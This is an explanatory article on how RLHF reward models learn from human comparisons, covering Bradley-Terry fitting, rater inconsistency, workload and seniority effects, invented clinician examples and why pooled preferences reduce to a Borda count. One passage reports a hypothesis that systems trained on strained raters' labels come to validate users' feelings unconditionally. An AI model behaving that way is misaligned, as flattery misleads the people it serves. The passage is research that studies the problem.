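# Reward models for human preferences that vary with context and rater group

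## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses. They then train an AI system, usually a language model, to give responses that get high scores from the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

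The Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical form of a reward model, gives each response a single score. This is a simplification, because judgements differ between people and even one person's judgements change over a day. A clinician may want a full page when rested but only two lines at the end of a busy shift. How well a single score represents these judgements depends on where the scores come from and how developers use them.

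### From two responses to a label

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method to train GPT-3 to follow general instructions, producing OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked several responses to each prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model on further prompts, using the reward model to score each response.

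In each comparison, the rater has the simple task of picking the better of two responses to a prompt. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and describes its effect on short wavelengths, while the other refers vaguely to light, the atmosphere and "stuff". The rater picks the first. Developers ask for comparisons because judging which of two answers is better is far easier than writing a good one, and because many requests, such as those for a poem or a kinder tone, have no correct answer to check against.

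The resulting label carries little information. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes interfaces where raters mark how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-point scale, and notes that developers commonly reduce this rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. "Chosen" also means only that the rater preferred the response to the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

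### The Bradley-Terry model

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, although Zermelo had arrived at it in 1928 while working on chess, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. In a reward model it takes this form:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two responses, and r is the score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The Elo rating system in chess similarly converts the gap between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other.

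Suppose a reward model gives one of two responses a score of 2.0 and the other 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the first response 69% of the time.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the log loss, which for one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and which they average over the whole dataset. If the rater in the example picks the first response, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater picks the second, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, and the push is larger the less likely the model had thought the choice: in proportion to 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Over many choices on a single pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of choices that went that way.

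In practice, raters rarely make many choices about the same pair of responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point to a public chatbot leaderboard where 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, with each model in over 26,000 comparisons. In reward modelling, a typical response appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model computes the score from the text. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Because the score depends on the text, training on a choice about one pair also changes the scores of similar responses. The method depends on this, but it also lets one rater's tastes affect the scores of responses that only other raters saw.

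The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.2 give the same 69% as 2.0 and 1.2, so comparisons can determine the scores only up to an added constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. When both responses answer the same prompt, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that their contractors' own written answers averaged 0. Comparison data can't be used to detect a rater who is harsh on everything, because the harshness lowers both scores equally. A rater's mood or circumstances can show up only if they change how much better one response looks than the other.

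### How the scores steer training

Once the reward model is in place, developers adjust the language model to raise its average score, less a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the exact solution: the best new model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

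Under this solution, a modest difference in score can have a large effect on the system's output. If the starting model was equally likely to give either of the two responses above, whose scores differ by 0.8, training to the optimum with β = 0.5 makes the first about five times as likely as the second. With β = 0.1, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the system almost never gives the second response, even though raters would have chosen it 31% of the time. Had the difference been −0.8, the system would almost never give the first response instead. The sign of a score difference can therefore matter much more than its size, which is important when different raters' judgements pull the difference in opposite directions.

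Developers can also use the scores in simpler ways. In rejection sampling, they generate many responses to each prompt and fine-tune on the ones that score highest. Best-of-N sampling skips the fine-tuning and returns the highest-scoring response to the user. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), another popular method, has no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It still has the same issue, because its loss comes from putting the solution above into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the score expressed as a ratio between the new and starting probabilities.

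Reward models are no longer limited to scalar scores. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models that judge by written rubrics, describes a shift towards generative reward models, which write out their reasoning or a critique as part of the evaluation. Some rubric methods extract their rules from preference data, so it still matters who made the comparisons and in what conditions.

### What the formula takes for granted

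Bradley-Terry gives each response one score, which is the same for all raters at all times. It can still accommodate disagreement, such as that among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, who agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly if each response has a fixed true value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases on the two responses is a random draw from a standard logistic distribution centred on zero. Raters can therefore disagree often, provided they do not disagree in a pattern. If juniors lean one way and seniors the other, or everybody leans one way on busy days, the biases are no longer independent draws around a common value, and the fitted score becomes some blend of the different judgements.

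Raters' choices also contain some randomness, called choice noise. A more general formula would be σ(k × score difference), where the scale parameter k is large for a rater who nearly always picks the response with the higher score and close to zero for one who is nearly guessing. For a difference of 0.8, the chance of picking the better-scored response is 60% at k = 0.5 and 83% at k = 2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as the special case in which the scale equals 1. Fixing k at 1 does no harm if k is the same for everyone, since the scores can be rescaled to compensate. It is a problem when k varies, because a rater who is careless when tired produces data similar to those of a rater who sees little difference between the two responses. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers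 at random, but they used the same 10% for all raters at all times.

The usual fitting procedure also assumes that the labels are independent given the scores, but the way they are collected violates this assumption. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking produced six to 36 comparisons. When they shuffled these into the dataset as separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, and they had to keep all the comparisons from one prompt together. This addressed the overlap within a ranking, but it would not address dependence between rankings, which can arise when a rater does many in a row or a whole team shares a deadline.

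All statistical models simplify, so none of this is a serious problem by itself. Lambert says bluntly in *Lecture 8* that human preferences drift and depend on framing, yet RLHF reduces them to one number. The departures matter if they are large and systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives at least some sign of instability, examining cases in which the same annotator gave identical content different scores.

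### Three meanings of "context"

The word "context" causes confusion in this literature, because researchers use it for three different things.

In machine learning, "context" most often means the prompt. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses the phrase "context (or prompt) x". Every reward model depends on context in this sense.

Context can also mean the other response in the pair. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, discuss a survey in which people judged which of two legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B 100% of the time and B beat C 67% of the time, yet A beat C only 70% of the time. No single set of scores can produce those figures, because B would have to score higher than C, and A should then beat C at least as often as it beats B. Their explanation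 is that people judge each pair on the features that stand out in it, and these differ from pair to pair. Munos and colleagues replace the score with a preference model that takes both responses at once, which can accommodate such patterns. But they interpret its output as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers one response to the other, so it still doesn't account for who is judging or what state they are in.

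The main subject here is the remaining meaning of context, the rater's circumstances. *Rater context* covers whatever can change for one person between judgements, such as workload, fatigue or time pressure. A *rater group* shares something lasting, such as seniority or profession. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw a similar line between a rater's current state and stable traits, and they write the score as r(x, y | s), where s is the rater's state. They hypothesize that this state affects judgements and propose a way to test it, but they do not report that the effect exists. They also observe that the datasets open to analysis usually contain the prompt, the responses and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes a rater's identity. Workload, breaks and time on task are mostly missing. When they are missing, they are *hidden context*,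 meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model.

### An invented example: clinicians and two answers

Suppose a hospital is building an assistant that answers clinical questions, and asks its clinicians which answers they prefer. For one question, they compare a thorough answer that explains the reasoning and exceptions with a brief one that gives only the recommendation. The clinicians differ in seniority, which defines their rater group, and in workload when they judge, which is the rater context. The numbers in this example are invented.

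| Clinician | Workload | True score difference (thorough minus brief) | Chance of choosing the thorough answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Low | +1.5 | 0.818 |
| Junior | High | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| Senior | Low | +0.5 | 0.622 |
| Senior | High | −1.5 | 0.182 |

The last column applies the logistic function to the column before it; for juniors at low workload, σ(1.5) = 0.818. The differences are called "true" because they generate the clinicians' choices; in real life, nobody can observe them. High workload lowers the difference by 2.0 for both juniors and seniors, and at either workload the difference is 1.0 lower for seniors than for juniors. Choice noise has a scale of 1 in every row, so busy clinicians in this example have different preferences from rested ones but are no more careless.

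## How workload, state and seniority change judgements

The evidence on how workload and seniority affect real raters is much less clear-cut than the hospital example. Researchers have asked people the same question twice, tested clinicians at the end of a shift or under time pressure, and compared experts with novices. Most of these studies used tasks with a right answer, such as finding a fracture, and only a few had people choose between two responses.

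### The same rater, asked twice

The simplest way to test whether someone's preferences are stable is to repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbot users like answers that draw on stored facts about them, ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%). They repeated their choice in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. The answers responded to the participants' own ChatGPT queries, so unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to explain the changes. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable and tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

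Ordinary choice noise could produce a figure of 68%. A rater who picks the better response with probability 0.8, independently each time, repeats the same choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A test like this therefore can't show by itself that anything about the rater changed between sessions. Showing that requires comparing repeats made in the same circumstances with repeats made in different ones. A junior clinician in the hospital example would make the same choice 70% of the time if asked twice at low workload, but only 42% of the time if the second session fell on a busy day. Without a record of the workload in each session, analysts can't tell the two kinds of repeat apart.

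Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ran a larger and rougher test on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful prompts are, both on scales of about 100 points. The team converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, which contains exact repeats, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no annotator saw the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

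These percentages are less reliable than they look. In an appendix, the team applied the same thresholds to a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and got 54.9%. The PluriHarms observations all come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt really is more harmful than the other. In 27% of the ratings of those four pairs, the annotator scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, and these ratings count towards the 35.7% even though they show good judgement.

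The three pairs that differ only in wording are a cleaner test. On these pairs, 29.2% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart and 16.7% were more than 30 apart. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to the same request in different words. Across all annotators, the rewording lowered that request's average score from 79.6 to 64.7, so the difference was to some extent a shared reaction to the wording.

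Both datasets also contain scores for single items, which, unlike comparisons, depend on how generous a rater is overall. Bradley-Terry models are fitted to comparisons, so the 68% from repeated comparisons is more relevant to them, even though it comes from only ten people.

### What an inconsistent rating can mean

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the same person had scored the same reply, from the same chatbot to the same prompt, more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The team sorted the cases into four types.

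| Type | Cases | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The rater had no preference and answered because the task required it | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The rater formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The rater misread the task or the reply | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
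| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The rater had a real view that was not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, fix the instructions or interface that caused an artifact, and train on genuine preferences. Constructed preferences are harder to handle, and they are the type closest to the clinicians' case. The reply about Kanye looks balanced to a rater thinking about fairness and evasive to one who wants an answer. The same doctor may find a long clinical answer careful at 9 a.m. and an obstacle at 6 p.m. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference for A over B can be defensible if someone prefers A in 75% of contexts. They object when the choice depends on something the model should not learn, such as the order in which the responses appeared.

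The classification depends on the researchers' judgement. They considered, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, so they unsurprisingly classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Because they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the 57% share of non-attitudes among them is weak evidence of the share among all ratings.

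### Inconsistent raters are also more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent PluriHarms annotators changed the average rating, which would not happen if inconsistency were pure noise. They measured consistency by comparing the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the variance of an equal number of that person's ratings drawn at random. The more consistent half of the annotators rated content 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts relative to panels drawn from everyone, and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11.

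A developer who screens raters for consistency would therefore end up with a stricter system, perhaps without meaning to. The strict raters are not necessarily right, because the measure also penalizes people for distinguishing mild prompts from severe ones within the same theme. Some of the "inconsistent" annotators may have been making finer distinctions.

Developers could not easily have identified these annotators in advance. Age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in consistency. Consistency varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008). The analysis of traits did not include workload or professional seniority. It also predicted how consistent a rater was, not which answers the rater preferred, so senior and junior raters could be equally consistent and still prefer different answers.

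Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection, among others, that richer statistical models, such as a Bradley-Terry model with parameters for each annotator, could account for the inconsistency. They reply that the four types need different treatment, since a non-attitude contains no information about values while a constructed preference contains some if the framing stays fixed. They add that a lean towards leniency is not symmetric noise. This reply is only partly convincing, because a choice-noise scale near zero describes a non-attitude well, and a model can represent a lenient group by giving it different scores. The harder problem is that without repeated items or records of the conditions, there is little data from which to estimate those parameters.

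They also argue that errors tied to particular conditions may not average out over many labels. The inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which is evidence against blaming careless raters. They calculate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. They concede that human feedback may become less central as developers turn to automatically checkable rewards and synthetic supervision, although they expect people to keep shaping what counts as safe or helpful. They also concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering out inconsistent raters makes a better reward model.

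### Fatigue and workload among people who label data

Repeated ratings show that judgements change, but not why. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had unusually detailed records, including the time of every label. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled about 3,500 tweets by sentiment between March and May. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The students, especially two of them, also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which can be a sign of inattentive labelling.

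Timing predicted agreement much better than speed did. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute and 0.65 on tweets where the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Speed did not explain the decline, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and the steepest fall in agreement, from 0.82 to 0.64, came after their pace had levelled off. This drop coincided with end-of-quarter tests and deadlines, and the researchers suggest that academic pressure led the students to spread their work over more days.

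One would expect a pattern like this if workload affected judgement, but it is weak evidence that workload was the cause. There were only three raters, and the calendar, the spacing of the labels and the students' boredom with the task all changed together. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting in the same room.

Other research on labelling provides little evidence for calibrating a model. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports signs of fatigue after an hour. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) had to assume a figure for the effect of fatigue on performance in order to simulate tired annotators, because the literature it reviewed gave none for specific tasks.

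*Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions online. A visible timer cut the average time on difficult questions from 17 seconds to 12, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.51.

### Tired and hurried clinicians

Medicine has better experiments, though they test accuracy rather than preference. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues in which 20 radiologists and 20 residents looked for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day of clinical work. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader finds a random fracture case more suspicious than a random normal one, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The AUC does not depend on how readily a reader calls something a fracture, so the drop resembles an increase in choice noise rather than a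 change in preference. If all pairs of cases were equally hard, it would correspond to the scale k falling from 1 to about 0.86, a modest effect compared with the reversal in the hospital example.

Time pressure had a much larger effect in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*. Participants first answered 16 clinical questions unaided and without a time limit, then answered them again with a search tool under low, medium or high time pressure. With the tool, they got 64.7% right under low pressure and 41.0% under high pressure. Most of this gap arose because searching helped the low-pressure group more, raising its score by 28.6 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for the high-pressure group.

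Studies in which doctors work from a case description alone have less consistent results. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, another review, cites an experiment in which 42 physicians diagnosed cases faster but less accurately when they believed they were falling behind. Two other studies in the review did not reproduce this result. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, the way a case was framed changed how often emergency physicians identified the diagnosis of interest, but time pressure did not.

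These results may differ because rushing harms judgement most when it makes people skip a step. A rushed rater may judge a long response by its length or tone instead of checking its facts as they normally would. That could change which response raters prefer, as well as how consistently they prefer it, but these experiments did not test this.

Studies of ordinary working days often find no effect of workload or fatigue on judgement. In *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, average workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next, but accuracy did not differ significantly between shifts. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found no evidence of decision fatigue in medical judgements at a national telephone advice service. They point out that most earlier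 evidence for it came from patterns found in existing records, without a hypothesis registered in advance. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments that also found no effect, although the third recruited only 30 residents.

Changing the question can affect judgements more than the rater's tiredness does. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment where annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came before one about offensive language, and 39.3% when it came after. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters compared answers to people seeking advice online. When they judged long-term benefit, answers written by GPT-4o overtook human comments polished by a language model at the top of their ranking. This is a true change of preference, because the raters applied a different standard to the same answers.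 If workload changes preferences, it may do so in a similar way, by making clinicians care about speed instead of completeness when they are busy.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out what would happen to a trained system if a rater's state did shift preferences in a consistent direction. Suppose raters normally choose response A with probability p, and under strain they choose it with probability p + δ. If a fraction f of the labels comes from strained raters, the average over all labels is

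(1 − f) × p + f × (p + δ) = p + fδ

With a fifth of labels affected (f = 0.2) and a shift of 15 percentage points (δ = 0.15), the average moves by 0.03, for example from 0.50 to 0.53. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not shrink this shift. (If raters share their working conditions, their labels are also correlated, which makes the shift harder to measure but no larger.)

The old score difference was zero, so a reward model that fits the new average exactly must raise it to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Training then multiplies the odds that the system gives A rather than B by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the drift penalty written β earlier. The odds rise by 27% if λ = 0.5 and more than triple if λ = 0.1. A shift of three percentage points in the labels can therefore greatly change the system's behaviour if the shift recurs across many similar prompts and the reward model learns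 it.

All of this is a hypothesis with an audit plan, and no effect has been measured yet. The values of f and δ are illustrative. The evidence that annotation work is stressful comes mainly from content moderation, where people view violent and abusive material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. They predict that strained raters will favour responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally, and that systems trained on those ratings will respond this way mostly to prompts about distress and loneliness, and hardly at all to neutral ones.

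Their proposed pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B, saved at successive stages of training, and measure features such as how early in a response the validation appears. The pilot can show whether these measurements work, but it can't link any difference to the raters' state. That would require records for individual raters or an experiment that compares ratings under stress and in neutral conditions. Evidence against the hypothesis would be easier to get from a company's own logs. The hypothesis would be much less convincing if the pattern of choices stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topic, model version and instructions, and if individual raters did not drift within a session.

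### Seniority and expertise

Among real radiologists, fatigue seems to affect juniors more, whereas in the hospital example the effects of workload and seniority add together. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes a study in which a day of reading scans made residents worse at detecting nodules on CT but did not affect attending radiologists, who have finished their training. In another study, radiologists took longer over each case after an overnight shift, and residents slowed down more than faculty. A model with one adjustment for fatigue and another for seniority can't capture this difference, because it applies the same fatigue adjustment to everyone.

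Studies of how seniors and juniors rate AI output are small, and their results differ. In *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, consultants rated an AI tool's diagnostic precision at 4.39 out of 5, while residents and fellows rated it at 3.51, with similar gaps on two other measures. The paper attributes this to more stringent criteria among experienced evaluators, which seems inconsistent with their higher scores. *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models* found no significant difference between four junior residents (overall average 4.15) and three senior residents (4.08). The seniors rated depth of explanation slightly higher, the opposite of what the hospital example assumes, but seven raters are too few to settle the question.

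Neither study shows that the groups would choose differently between two responses, since one group may score everything higher. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) comes closer to showing a difference in preference. Participants used a standard assistant and one that adapted its answers to their expertise. Experts thought the adapted version matched their level better, while non-experts favoured the standard one, possibly because the adapted answers still contained advanced terms. Pooling the two groups would hide their disagreement about which assistant is better.

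Professionals with similar training also disagree a great deal. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Agreement was 0.244 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. Each physician answered each case once, so some of the disagreement may be random variation in their choices. But 11 of the 25 physicians weighed values such as autonomy and avoiding harm unequally, to a degree that chance alone would produce in only one or two. Knowing that a rater is a physician therefore seems to be only a rough guide to what they will prefer.

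Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) planned for such disagreement in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*. They wrote 57 questions about triage and documentation to have several plausible answers, and eight experts in psychiatry rated the possible answers. Agreement ranged from slightly below zero on some questions to 0.8 on others. The team kept the contested questions because they believed that most of the variation was legitimate and that some experts are stricter than others. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which each expert has a slope, equivalent to the scale k, and an offset.

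An item's difficulty can affect agreement more than who judges it. In the three studies covered by *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the researchers' own coders disagreed with the original expert labels no more than they disagreed with each other. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models labelled differently. If senior clinicians handle the difficult questions and juniors the routine ones, seniors will show more disagreement even if both groups would judge any given question the same way.

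Large preference datasets usually lack the records needed to answer these questions. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues collected 18,685 comparisons of answers from 13 clinical language models, made by 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. They found that models that clinicians often preferred could still give harmful or inaccurate answers at substantial rates, and that these failures varied by medical specialty. Their abstract mentions specialty and country, but not seniority or workload. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, reworded prompts or timing data their tests needed.

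Seniority is easier to record than workload, because a rater can state it once when signing up, while workload has to be recorded with every judgement. Abdulmumin and colleagues could connect their students' falling agreement to the exam calendar only because the software had stored the time of each label.

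## What the standard model learns when raters differ

If the hospital has no record of which clinician judged each pair of answers or how busy they were, it can only fit a pooled model, a single Bradley-Terry model trained on everyone's comparisons. The pooled model still gives each answer a score, but that score may not match any clinician's judgement.

### The clinicians' choices, pooled

Suppose each of the four kinds of clinician in the hospital example supplies a quarter of the labels. The chance that a label favours the thorough answer is then

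(0.818 + 0.378 + 0.622 + 0.182) / 4 = 0.5

and the score difference that fits best is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The pooled model treats the two answers as equally good, although every clinician in the example prefers one of them. From the fitted scores alone, the hospital could not tell its staff from a staff that had no view on length.

Now suppose 70% of the labels come from high-workload shifts, with juniors and seniors still equally represented. Clinicians choose the thorough answer 72% of the time at low workload and 28% at high workload, so the pooled chance is 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.412. The fitted difference is ln(0.412/0.588) = −0.36.

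| Share of labels from busy shifts | Pooled chance of choosing the thorough answer | Fitted difference | Trained system's odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.588 | +0.36 | 35 to 1 for thorough |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0 | Even |
| 70% | 0.412 | −0.36 | 35 to 1 for brief |

The last column assumes that the starting model gives either answer equally often. Each clinician's preferences are the same in every row, so the staffing schedule alone determines which answer the system gives, and it gives that answer to rested and busy clinicians alike. The mix of seniority has a smaller effect. If juniors supply 70% of the labels and workload is balanced, the fitted difference is +0.16.

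Without a drift penalty, a small change in the mix of raters can completely change which response the system gives. Munos and colleagues describe three types of rater, in nearly equal numbers, judging three responses. The system that maximises the reward always gives one particular response if one type of rater is slightly rarer than the others, and always gives a different one if that type is slightly more common.

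### Why a mixture of raters breaks the formula

With only two answers, a Bradley-Terry model can match any pooled percentage, because there is only one to match. With three or more, it usually cannot match them all. In a Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. Pooling raters averages their probabilities, and the averages usually break this rule.

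Suppose half the raters are attentive and score A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, while the other half guess. Attentive raters choose A over B 88% of the time, so the whole pool does so 69% of the time. The same percentages hold for B over C. A Bradley-Terry model adds the log-odds of the two comparisons, 0.80 each, and so predicts that the pool will choose A over C 83% of the time. The true figure is 74%, because attentive raters choose A 98% of the time and guessers 50%. No three scores reproduce all three of the pool's percentages. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models.

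Pooled preferences can even form a cycle when every rater is consistent. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Condorcet's paradox in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. A third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score.

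### The pooled ranking is a Borda count

When no scores fit every pair, the model settles on a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that it ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the alternatives:

Borda(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century.

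In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher score. They trace its key equation back to Zermelo. At the best fit, the derivative of the log loss with respect to each score is zero, which implies that each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, or Borda count. The predicted average for response a is the mean of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all b, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. This is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a higher average requires a higher score.

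The fit therefore gets each response's average right but can get particular pairs badly wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which raters always choose the one with the higher utility, meaning the one worth more to them.

| Response | Utility to raters | Average utility | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of raters, 0 to 40% | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
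| B | 3 to 90% of raters, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

A has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. B still gets the highest score because raters choose it over C so often. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores imply that raters choose A over B 46% of the time, but the actual rate is 60%.

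Borda counts also reward strategic voting. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 65% to 35% and A would come first. A clinician who strongly wanted thorough answers could likewise mark down a rival answer they thought was good.

### Strong preferences count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly and seriously harms the students who need the money. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by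 10 for the other 20%. Its average utility is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, but users prefer it in only 20% of comparisons.

This happens because a Borda count uses only how each rater ranks the responses. A rater's favorite response counts the same whether the rater values it slightly more than the others or a hundred times more. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

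Halpern and colleagues similarly describe Borda as favouring responses that many people find acceptable over those that divide them. The usual complaint is that the winners are bland. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of user judge summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
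| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

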